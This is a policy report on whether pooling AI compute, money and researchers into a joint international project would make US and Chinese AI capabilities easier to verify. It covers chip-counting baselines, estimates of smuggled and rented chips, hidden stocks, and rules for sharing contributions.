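# Pooling AI Resources in a Joint International Project to Make National Capabilities Easier to Verify

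## What pooling is supposed to do, and why states cannot check each other's AI today

Pooling AI resources means that two or more states move computing power, money and researchers out of their national programmes and into a joint project that none of them controls alone. States might do this to share costs. Pooling could also help rivals who distrust each other, because a state that has handed over much of what it needs to build powerful AI leaves its rivals with less to check. Easier checking may make agreements to limit AI easier to reach.

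Pooling is meant to ease an old problem that game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two rivals would both be better off if neither built a dangerous kind of AI than if both did. Each would still do best by building it while the other held back, and worst by holding back alone, so both build it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from this dilemma. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can escape it, but only if each can detect the other's cheating and respond to it.

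An example with invented payoffs shows how much depends on how quickly cheating is detected. Suppose each state gains 3 a year when both hold back and 1 a year when both race. A state that races while its rival holds back gains 5, and the rival gets nothing. A cheat therefore gains 5 a year until the rival notices, and 1 a year after that, when both are racing. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on next year's gains compared with this year's. If cheating goes unnoticed for k years, it is worth a weighted average of 5 − 4δᵏ a year, while honesty is worth 3. Honesty is worth at least as much as cheating only when δᵏ is at least one half. A state therefore keeps the deal if its δ is at least 0.5 when detection takes one year, or at least about 0.84 when it takes four. If the rival never notices, cheating is worth more than honesty for any δ below 1.

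The model also assumes that states can respond in a later round. If a secret AI project could give a state a lasting lead within a year or two, its rival has to detect the project before it finishes, because punishment afterwards may come too late.

States have behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. They concluded the Chemical Weapons Convention only after negotiators had solved its verification problem, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought a secret violation was unlikely to threaten them seriously. Harack and colleagues think AI may be more like the chemical case, because states that see it as strategically valuable enough will want strong assurance before they sign anything.

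### What there is to check

Developers build an AI model from data (the text and other material it learns from), algorithms (the code that turns the data into a model) and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI). Specialised chips supply most of this power. Companies and governments install them by the thousand in data centres, buildings that provide the electricity and cooling the chips need. Chips differ in computing power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the power of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia.

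Training produces a set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and needs only enough compute to run it. A frontier training run trains a model at or beyond the largest scale yet reached. By mid-2025, the largest models took tens of thousands of leading chips and hundreds of millions of dollars to create.

Nobody can tell what a model can do just by inspecting its weights. Even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Proposals for international agreements therefore tend to focus on the inputs to AI, especially compute, which frontier models require. Large clusters of chips are hard to overlook because they take up space and draw a lot of power. Inspectors can count chips and measure what they do. Supply is also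 concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

The Board adds that a government can withhold chips from others, whereas data and algorithms spread by copying. This matters for pooling because a state gives up a chip when it hands it over, but it may keep a copy of a file and would find it extremely hard to show that it has not.

Compute is still only a rough guide to capability. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumptions that algorithms may improve quickly, so that a given number of chips can do far more, and that developers can train one large model across many scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If both are true, a modest secret stock of chips could become more dangerous every year, and analysts who search satellite photographs for one enormous building may be looking for the wrong thing.

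### Why a declaration is not enough

Verification is any process that lets members of an agreement assess each other's compliance. The prover is the state showing that it complies, and the verifier is the state or institution that checks. In most agreements, each state is both. A sensible verifier assumes that the prover will cheat wherever it can get away with it, even if the prover is also sincerely trying to look honest.

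States can verify some agreements without help from the country being checked. The naval treaties of the early twentieth century had no inspectors because governments thought nobody could hide a fleet under construction. AI is harder to check from outside. Satellites and spies can reveal the broad shape of a rival's effort, such as new data centres and the power plants beside them, but they cannot reliably reveal what the chips inside are computing. From above, a data centre training a new frontier model may look much like one answering customers' questions.

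So the verifier needs the prover to declare what it has, and then has to check the declaration for correctness (whether the declared facts are true) and completeness (whether the state declared everything). If a government declares 50,000 chips at a certain site, inspectors can go there and count them, but if it declares that it has no secret project, there is no site to visit. Harack and colleagues compare this to nuclear weapons, where a state can prove that it has the bomb by detonating one but has no comparable way to prove that it has none. Similarly, a government might document every experiment one research team ran and still be unable to show that no other team exists.

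Inspectors have partial remedies. They start from declared sites, where the claims are concrete, and look elsewhere for gaps and contradictions. They can also count chips. If they have a good estimate of how many chips a state owns, every chip they account for is one fewer that could be running in secret. But secret chip production would make that estimate too low.

In an illustrative example, State A holds 10 million H100-equivalents, and State B can estimate that total to within 5%. State B holds 3 million, and State A can estimate that total to within 15%. Even after an honest count of every declared chip, B cannot rule out that A has another 500,000, and A cannot rule out that B has another 450,000. B could therefore hide nearly as much compute as A, even though it holds less than a third as much.

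No real scheme removes this kind of doubt entirely. In 1988, US Secretary of State George Shultz testified about the treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," he said, but he judged the treaty's checks good enough. An AI agreement would have to meet the same standard.

A state could settle many doubts by opening every building to inspectors, but this would also expose its secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors because he feared that they would learn about his security apparatus and that foreign powers would use the knowledge to attack his regime. Biological weapons lack a verification protocol for a similar reason. Effective checks would have taken inspectors into civilian biotechnology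 firms and might have exposed trade secrets. With AI, even a list of chip locations is sensitive. Inspectors would want to confirm that every chip is where the state said it was, but military leaders who think those chips are essential in wartime will not want an enemy to have the list.

The tradeoff is mildest when the information is not sensitive, when the check reveals little beyond compliance, or when the rival's spies already know most of it. Much technical work aims to make such narrow checks possible, with hardware that would let one party prove that a computation followed the rules without revealing the computation. Experts disagree widely about how close this is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives a range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossibility.

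### The proposal to pool

Pooling avoids this obstacle. A state that cannot safely show a rival how it uses its chips could instead give up sole control of some of them.

Harack and colleagues treat pooling as one of five families of AI agreement. (In the others, states transfer knowledge, transfer resources, prepare for emergencies, or regulate AI under common rules.) States that pool put resources into a cooperative project under a new third-party institution. The discussion, in section 4.3 of their study, takes up about two pages, mostly on what such a project might be for. The idea that pooling could help states check each other appears in footnote 305, which is three sentences long and contains four separate claims:

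1. Resources in a pool may be difficult to return to national use.
2. Pooling can make states less threatening to each other.
3. Pooling can make it easier to verify what a state claims about the resources it has left.
4. Pooling can be part of a deliberate strategy of making agreements more and more robust.

The footnote gives no model, numbers or worked case for these four claims, and it words them cautiously ("may", "can"). All four are plausible, but each depends on conditions that a three-sentence footnote is too short to spell out.

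How hard it is for a state to get its resources back depends on what they are and where they are held. A state could use soldiers to retake chips held on its own soil, and Harack and colleagues insist that any scheme must account for the possibility of the host state seizing a site by force. Chips are harder to recover from a neutral data centre, which is controlled by a third party and which both sides have inspected and keep monitoring. Money cannot be recovered once the project has spent it. Governments can call their researchers home at any time, and the researchers will take everything they have learned with them.

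Pooling makes states less threatening to each other only to the extent that it puts resources out of their reach. If State A can recover its chips in a week, State B has gained a week's warning but not much more safety. Where the resources do stay out of reach, the benefit could be large. Harack and colleagues describe two ways an AI race could lead to war. The race could become so expensive that a state would rather fight than keep up, or one state could attack because it fears that another is about to pull decisively ahead. A joint project that nobody can raid would ease both pressures. The project's outputs matter too, because members that each take home the weights of a very powerful model may fear each other more than they did before.

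The whole approach depends on the claim that pooling makes a state's remaining AI resources easier to verify, which is only partly obvious. Pooling clearly makes it easier to check that a state's declarations are correct. Suppose State A has 10 million H100-equivalents and puts 8 million into the pool. State B then has 2 million left to inspect on A's territory, and has to ask for entry to fewer sensitive buildings.

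Moving chips that State B already knew about does not help B judge whether its count of A's chips is complete. B was unsure about 500,000 H100-equivalents before the transfer and is just as unsure afterward. If those chips exist, they now equal a quarter of A's known holdings at home, up from a twentieth before the transfer, which makes the uncertainty more serious. However, a secret project using them would have to compete with a joint project at least sixteen times as big. Which comparison matters more depends on what the hidden chips could do on their own, and that may change from year to year because algorithms are improving fast.

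Pooling might reduce what a state can hide by occupying the people it would need for secret work. Harack and colleagues observe that the more money and skilled people a country invests in known chip production, the less it has for secret production. The same reasoning could apply to a pool that absorbed most of a country's leading AI researchers, although they do not take the argument that far. They also expect AI to increasingly take over the work that now needs such people, which would weaken this constraint.

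The claim about increasingly robust agreements is better supported, because the study returns to it when discussing where to put hardware. States could move compute to neutral territory gradually and in lockstep, so that each step increases what a state would lose by leaving. No state would have to risk everything at the start. But in the early steps each state would still have most of its chips at home, so the pool would offer the least reassurance when the parties trust each other least.

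### Four kinds of pool, and one generous rating

How much verification a pool needs depends on its purpose. The mildest version Harack and colleagues describe would serve a shared international goal, such as the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. A second would build "defensive" AI to help protect humanity from misuse, accidents or AI systems that have escaped human control. A more ambitious pool would aim to build transformative AI, which could change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. This could be one of the largest AI projects in the world, but its members would remain free to run rival projects at home.

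In the most demanding version of pooling, states would develop "systemically risky" AI only in a single joint project and would ban any other institution from developing it. Such AI could create extraordinary dangers for many countries at once. The arrangement is meant to end a costly race and bring the most dangerous work under common political control.

Harack and colleagues rate each family of agreements on whether states could verify an example of it today, and whether they could do so after five years of serious effort. They answer yes to both for pooling, but for regulating the computations in data centres they answer no today and yes in five years. They are confident about pooling because states regularly set up joint institutions, whose members usually receive enough information to see that nobody is misusing their contributions. Most of these precedents involve fairly low stakes,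 but the European Coal and Steel Community, in which six countries placed those industries under a common authority in the 1950s, directly affected its members' security and prosperity.

That rating covers only whether members can tell that the project is using their chips and money as agreed, not whether one of them has hidden another half a million chips elsewhere. Hidden chips hardly matter for a pool that works on development goals, and the example that received the rating was a pool for an international goal. They matter more than anything else for a single project with a ban on rivals, because the ban applies to all compute outside the pool. Enforcing it means regulating data centre computations, which the same study describes as unverifiable today. The rating is therefore not evidence that the United States and China could already verify a joint project of that kind.

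### Where diplomacy stands

So far the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have agreed to talk. On 25 September 2026, at the end of a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, together with a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The next exchange was to take place "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

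On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about an upcoming session in Shenzhen where the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

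Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), includes no mention of a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place in the form the two governments had announced. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

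Nothing announced so far requires either country to declare its chips, admit inspectors or contribute to a joint project. Even the incident channel, as the two governments have described it, would carry only what each chose to report.

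## Counting what each state holds and estimating what it could hide

Before two rivals can pool compute, they need to agree on a baseline figure for how much each holds at the start. Without one, a state could hand over half its chips and claim they were nearly all it had, and nobody could contradict it. Inspectors can build a baseline from several kinds of evidence, but each kind covers some chips well and others badly, and some doubt will remain however they combine them.

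### What inspectors would count

The count starts with sales records, because few companies design AI chips and even fewer make them. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a database from a research group that tracks the AI industry, covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, whose chips supply the large majority of the world's AI compute. The records go back to 2022 for Nvidia, but only to 2023 or 2024 for the others. They show how many chips left each company, but not where the chips are now or whether anyone has switched them on. Delivered chips can sit unused for a while until a building and a power supply are ready.

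Company accounts help to establish who bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) draws on company disclosures and outside analysts' work to estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An inspector counting American chips could therefore start with these five companies' accounts. But Epoch AI notes that most developers of frontier models do not own the chips they use, so the inspector would also need rental contracts.

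A chip registry would be a more direct method, listing every chip by serial number, owner and address. Owners would have to report each sale or move. The registry would be most reliable for chips made after it opened. Officials would have to trace older chips through their past buyers, some of whom may have gone out of business or have reasons to withhold information.

Inspectors would then compare these records with declared data centres. Public information about individual sites is limited. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covered an estimated 10–20% of world capacity as of March 2025, because some companies and countries publish much less than others. States would have to declare most of the rest.

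Power use offers a check on those declarations. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the servers, network and cooling around it roughly double that. A stock of 500,000 H100s would need about 700 megawatts, most of the output of a large power station. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so 400 megawatts might be enough to match them. Analysts could probably spot a single new site of that size in satellite images from its cooling equipment and power lines. If a government split the same computing power among a hundred sites, each would need only 4 to 7 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary industrial building.

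### How well outsiders can count today

Customs records show roughly how the world's compute is divided by country. Since 2022, 72% of it has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the compute that Chinese organisations had obtained through each route by about the end of 2025 and adds up the estimates. The analyst thinks each 90% range in the table has a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

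| Route | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.35 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The total is about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Without the rented compute it would be about 9%, close to Epoch AI's 10%. A second ChinaTalk analyst made an independent estimate based on how much compute Chinese models seemed to need, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both methods involve a lot of guesswork, and ChinaTalk is confident of the number only to within an order of magnitude.

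The range for the total may be somewhat too wide. Its ends match the sums of the four low figures and the four high figures, as though all four estimates had to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and a rough calculation gives a range of about 2.2 to 4.0 million. The top of that range is still 1.2 million above the middle estimate.

Of all the routes, smuggling has the most uncertain estimate relative to its size. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI used two methods. In the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gave a middle estimate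 of 530,000. In the second, it estimated how many dealers were selling restricted chips inside China and how many chips each sold, which gave a middle estimate of 700,000.

The weakest part of these estimates is the assumed share of smuggling that comes to light. Epoch AI guesses about a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allows for anything from a tenth to well over half. A single court case can therefore change the total a lot. When US prosecutors charged people at the server maker Supermicro with diverting billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk's middle estimate for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000.

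Chips smuggled into China are hidden from the US government but not necessarily from the Chinese government, since selling them is legal inside China and many probably do ordinary commercial work. China could declare them under an agreement, and would be more likely to do so if the United States promised not to punish the companies that owned them.

Chinese-made chips pose a different problem because the sales records are in China. ChinaTalk could use company reports, and its estimate for these chips has a narrower range than its estimates for smuggled and rented compute. But a government planning to cheat might tell its chipmakers to under-report, and foreign inspectors would need access to the factories to detect this. For now the quantities are fairly small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

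Two states could agree on how many chips each holds and still disagree about how much computing power those chips provide. Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many simple calculations each can do per second. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with US export rules, and the roughly 1.5 million it sold to China amount to only about 224,000 H100-equivalents by this measure. Yet the H20 has unusually fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at running finished models. Nobody has publicly tested how close Huawei's chips come to their advertised performance. The states would therefore need to agree on a conversion table before they started counting.

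### Compute rented abroad

Renting is the largest route in ChinaTalk's table and has the widest range in absolute terms. Much of the rented compute is in South-East Asia, where Chinese companies use data centres full of advanced American chips. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute served customers based in China, and none would say.

In November 2026 BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau, announced a rule to stop companies from getting round restrictions on chips by renting them in third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains the terms. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in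 China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is based in the United States and the exporter reports the transaction.

Licensing could make counting easier, because applications and reports create records of who rents what, but it could also make counting harder if customers who lose legal access turn to front companies or smugglers. Which effect is larger will depend on how many licences the United States grants and how carefully it checks applicants.

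A pooling agreement would also have to decide how to assign rented chips to countries. A chip in Malaysia might have an American owner and a Chinese user. If each state applied its own rule, several might count the same chip, or none might. The simplest rule would be to count each chip once, in the country where it is located, and list the renter separately. A government planning secret work would have reason to avoid rented chips anyway, since the owner can cut off access and may notice what the customer is doing.

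### What a state could hide

Once the parties have a baseline, simple accounting applies to each state:

total = pooled + declared remainder + hidden stock

The pooled chips are in the joint project's hands, and inspectors can count the declared remainder at home. The hidden stock is whatever is left after subtracting both from the total:

hidden stock = total − pooled − declared remainder

The verifier can only estimate the other side's total, so it can calculate only an upper limit on what that side might be hiding. In the illustrative example, State A's true total could be as high as 10.5 million H100-equivalents, 5% above B's estimate. Suppose A declares 10 million. Subtracting A's pooled chips and its declared remainder from 10.5 million gives a limit of 10.5 − 0 − 10 = 0.5 million if A pools nothing, 10.5 − 5 − 5 = 0.5 million if it pools 5 million, and 10.5 − 8 − 2 = 0.5 million if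 it pools 8 million. The limit stays the same because every chip A adds to the pool reduces its declared remainder by one.

The same happens with State B, whose total could be as high as 3.45 million, 15% above A's estimate. If B pools 2.4 million and declares another 0.6 million, it could be hiding up to 0.45 million, the same amount as before it pooled anything.

The limit depends on how much a state declares. If A pooled 8 million but declared only another 1.8 million, it could be hiding up to 0.7 million. If it declared 2.3 million and inspectors found them all, the limit would fall to 0.2 million. A state that owns more than its rival thought can therefore reassure the rival by declaring the surplus, although it may be reluctant to reveal that the rival had underestimated it.

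These limits treat the error ranges as hard boundaries. Suppose instead that "within 5%" means a 90% range like those in the table, with the remaining 10% split evenly above and below. Before the count, there is a 5% chance that A has more than 10.5 million chips. Once inspectors have counted 10 million, the total cannot be lower, which eliminates half of the original probability. If B has no other evidence about A's honesty, the chance that A is hiding more than 500,000 chips is then 5% divided by 50%, or 10%. Finding every declared chip can therefore make B more worried about a large hidden stock, because the count rules out the possibility that A had fewer chips than B thought.

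Public estimates of real holdings are much less precise than the example assumes. If China declared 2.8 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's upper estimate would allow for another 2 million undeclared, or 71% of the declared amount. The narrower range of 2.2 to 4.0 million would still allow for 1.2 million. Intelligence agencies may have better estimates than newsletters, and inspectors with access to company records would certainly do better. But States A and B would need to do a good deal of work to reach the example's 5% and 15%.

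### Narrowing the range afterwards

Because the doubt comes from the total, verifiers can reduce it by estimating the total more accurately or by finding the hidden chips. Supply-chain audits improve the estimate. An auditor starts with the number of chips that left the factory, subtracts those that inspectors have located or owners have verifiably scrapped, and looks for the rest.

A case from Malaysia shows how this works on a small scale. Megaspeed, a cloud company from Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI's estimate includes the roughly 50,000 missing chips among its allegations, but leaves open the possibility that none of them reached China. Investigators can use the gap to identify a company to question, but not to determine where the chips went.

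Trade statistics can reveal similar gaps without anyone's permission. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has combined similar trade data with company records and Chinese government documents to study how restricted chips reach China. These methods work partly because smugglers have to sell to customers, and the sales leave invoices. A state diverting chips from its own factories to its army might leave far fewer traces abroad.

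If audits cut the error in B's estimate of A's total from 5% to 2%, A's possible hidden stock would fall from 500,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents. If they cut the error in A's estimate of B's total from 15% to 5%, B's possible hidden stock would fall from 450,000 to 150,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they suggest that inspectors should spend more of their time on A's total, because in this example each percentage point of error there could hide more than three times as many chips as a percentage point of error in B's.

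To find the chips themselves, a verifier that notices a strange power line or an unexplained shipment could ask to inspect the building at short notice. Governments dislike exposing their secrets, and a country that accuses another risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the right to request a challenge inspection, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. An AI agreement might do better if it made such visits routine, allowing each side a set number a year without having to accuse anyone.

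Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers can raise suspicions that justify an inspection. Imagine a secret project with 1,000 staff, each of whom has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of telling an outsider. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and within three years it is about 95%. With only 100 staff, the figures are about 10% and 26%. These odds are invented, and a government would choose its staff for loyalty, but the example shows why projects become harder to keep secret as they grow. It also shows why AI that replaces human researchers would help a cheat both by speeding up the work and by leaving fewer people who might talk.

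### South Africa's uranium

The closest precedent for checking whether such a baseline is complete is the nuclear inspections in South Africa. The government had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the agency had to judge whether anything was missing. South Africa did not publicly admit building the weapons until March 1993, well after inspections had begun.

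The inspectors used old operating records from the enrichment plant to calculate how much weapons-grade uranium it could have produced, and compared the result with the stock they found. They also visited former weapons sites and talked to people who had worked on the programme. By September 1993, the agency could report that it had found no sign that the declared inventory was incomplete.

This was a judgement about consistency, and some doubt remained because the calculation depended on how much useful uranium had left the plant in its waste, which nobody could establish exactly years later. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in South Africa remained in peaceful use only in 2010, after it had gained wider inspection rights and 19 years after the country joined the treaty.

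South Africa was also a favourable case. Its government wanted to prove that it had given up the bomb and let inspectors see far more than the rules required. It had made its weapons-grade uranium in one plant and kept the plant's records. A verifier counting AI chips would have some advantages, because chips can be counted one by one and have serial numbers, and the companies that make them keep modern sales records. But it would be dealing with a rival that still wanted powerful AI, and chips are much easier to move than an enrichment plant.

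### How large could a secret project be?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, tried to answer this question in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. Its full title includes "Plan A" because it recommends what governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, open their data centres to each other and delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The plan does not involve the kind of joint project this report examines, but it faces the same problem of hidden chips.

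In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that month, Kokotajlo estimated that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress would be in large data centres belonging to big companies, so governments would not need to track down laptops or the servers of small firms. Under the plan, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, the two governments would send auditors to the few factories that make advanced chips and allow sales only to licensed customers. They would trace older chips through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The forecasters think this would locate 98.5% of existing chips.

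They then considered how many chips China could divert if it began preparing a year before the deal. Assuming that both sides were competent, they estimated an 80% chance that it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. Their middle estimate was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone would find the project later. The scenario's branch about cheating uses a smaller figure, about 500,000, compared with about 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029. In that branch, the Chinese government hides the chips under a hydroelectric power station, which supplies their electricity.

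These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of the world's compute. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the United States could be confident of having at least 98.5% of China's chips under inspection, but that follows only if the untraced chips are spread evenly around the world. If China held 10% of the world's compute, as Epoch AI's recent figure suggests, and all the untraced chips were Chinese, a hidden 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's holdings, close to the 15% uncertainty about State B in the illustrative example.

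The chance that inspectors would find such a project is harder to estimate. One member of the team that wrote the scenario thinks inspectors would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents by 2040, even without new technology such as reliable lie detectors, but is less sure of this than of the rest of the argument. Team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they list the subject among those that most need further research.

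Their main reassurance is that a project of this size would be slow. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so a secret project with 500,000 would have one two-hundredth of the research compute of the visible projects combined. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters calculated that even the untraced 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo was a little more cautious in the interview. He said hidden compute would pose little threat within a couple of years but could do a great deal over decades.

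He also addressed people who think a small project could succeed much faster. If a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, he said, today's companies could use their far greater compute to get there in months, so the world without an agreement is even more dangerous than it looks. This is a good reason to prefer an agreement to an open race, but it does not show that the agreement would hold. The visible projects in Plan A pause for years when they reach the level of top human experts, and a hidden project could use those years to catch up.

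The comparison also depends on the world's total compute. In the illustrative example, the two states have a combined 13 million H100-equivalents, so a hidden stock of 500,000 would be nearly 4% of the total. In the Plan A scenario, the same number of chips is only 0.25%. A hidden stock would therefore be a larger share of the total for states that started counting early, but growth could shrink that share quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's compute capacity grew about 2.6-fold in a year. If State A's holdings grew at that rate and inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, 500,000 hidden H100-equivalents would fall from 5% of its known compute to about 2% after one year and 0.7% after two. However, better algorithms would let the same hidden chips do more each year.

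## Choosing what to pool and how much each state gives

Once two states have agreed how much each holds, they have to decide what to pool and how much each will give. A contribution makes checking easier only if the resource leaves the national programme. Negotiators can judge compute, money and people alike by how hard it would be for a state to get back or replace what it gave, and how easily its rival can see that the resource has gone.

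### Compute, money and people

Of the resources states could pool, money helps verification least. The joint project's accounts could show that State A had paid in $50 billion, but not that A was spending any less at home. A could borrow another $50 billion and keep funding its own programme as before. Belfield expects governments to pay for a joint project mostly by borrowing (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024). This would put some pressure on taxes and other budgets, but a government that thought its security depended on AI would probably cut other spending before AI. Money helps with verification only when the project spends it on something scarce. If the project buys chips that national programmes would otherwise have bought, those programmes end up smaller, but then inspectors might as well count the chips instead of the money.

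Researchers are a better resource to pool, because the best ones are hard to replace. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) suggests that Meta struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of compute and data, partly because it had too few leading researchers. A rival would probably notice if a country's most famous researchers moved to a joint laboratory, though it might miss a hundred good engineers who stayed behind. But researchers who join the project can also leave it. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and Abecassis and colleagues hope that a joint project could "call home" many of them. A national programme could recruit researchers back from the joint project in the same way. Rules for staff might slow this down, but no government can transfer a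 researcher permanently.

Compute meets the test best because a chip can work in only one place at a time and inspectors can count it when it arrives. Belfield also notes that few companies could supply a replacement. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. Chips still fail the test if they are somewhere the state can seize them back. A state can also buy more chips, though not as quickly as it can borrow money.

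Data and algorithms may help the project build a better model, but a state that contributes them can keep copies, so its rival has just as much to verify as before.

### Three ways to share the burden

Suppose the two states in the illustrative example pool chips, and State B gives 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or 60% of what it has. The table shows three possible rules for how much State A should give, in millions of H100-equivalents.

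| Rule | A gives | A keeps | B keeps | A's lead at home | A's share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 to 1 | – |
| Equal amounts | 1.8 | 8.2 | 1.2 | 6.8 to 1 | 50% |
| Proportional (60% each) | 6.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| Equal remainders | 8.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 to 1 | 83% |

B would refuse to contribute the same number of chips as A, because it would give up more than half its chips while A gave up less than a fifth. The ratio of A's chips at home to B's would double. B would get half the chips in the pool, but the whole pool would hold only 3.6 million, less than half of what A kept at home.

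Under equal remainders, A would refuse because it would hand over 88% of its chips and lose its lead. It might even fall behind B. If B were hiding the full 450,000 H100-equivalents that A cannot rule out, B would have 1.65 million outside the pool against A's 1.2 million. A could accept equal remainders only if it trusted its count of B's chips far more than it does in the example.

The proportional rule is the most likely compromise because it leaves the ratio between the two national programmes unchanged, but it has drawbacks for both sides. A's lead would shrink from 7 million H100-equivalents to 2.8 million, and the chips B might be hiding would matter more, rising from under 5% of what A has at home to 11%. B would be agreeing by treaty to remain permanently the weaker party. Japan accepted something similar in a 1922 naval treaty, which allowed it three tons of battleships for every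 five that Britain and the United States each had, but in the 1930s it demanded equality and left the treaty.

The rules also differ in how much a state gains by understating its baseline. Suppose A declares 9.5 million and hides the other 500,000. Under the proportional rule it gives 5.7 million instead of 6 million, so it keeps an extra 300,000. Under equal remainders it gives 8.3 million instead of 8.8 million and keeps the full 500,000. Under equal amounts it gives 1.8 million either way and gains nothing. B would be suspicious of the low declaration but could not prove that A was lying, because 9.5 million is within B's margin of error. The equal-remainders rule, which would leave the two states most equal, therefore needs the most accurate count.

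A state that gives more could get something else in return. Belfield's favoured precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States sorted its allies into three tiers. A country's tier reflected how much it paid, how much technology it received, whether it could bid for contracts and how early it got the aircraft. A pool could similarly offer votes or earlier access to new models. But if each state's share of the votes matched its share of the chips under the proportional rule, A would have 77% of the votes and could outvote B on everything, so B might care more about the voting rules than about the number of chips.

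### The companies that own the chips

Companies own most of the world's AI compute, although the example treats the chips as government-owned. A government that wants to pool this compute has to buy, requisition or redirect it.

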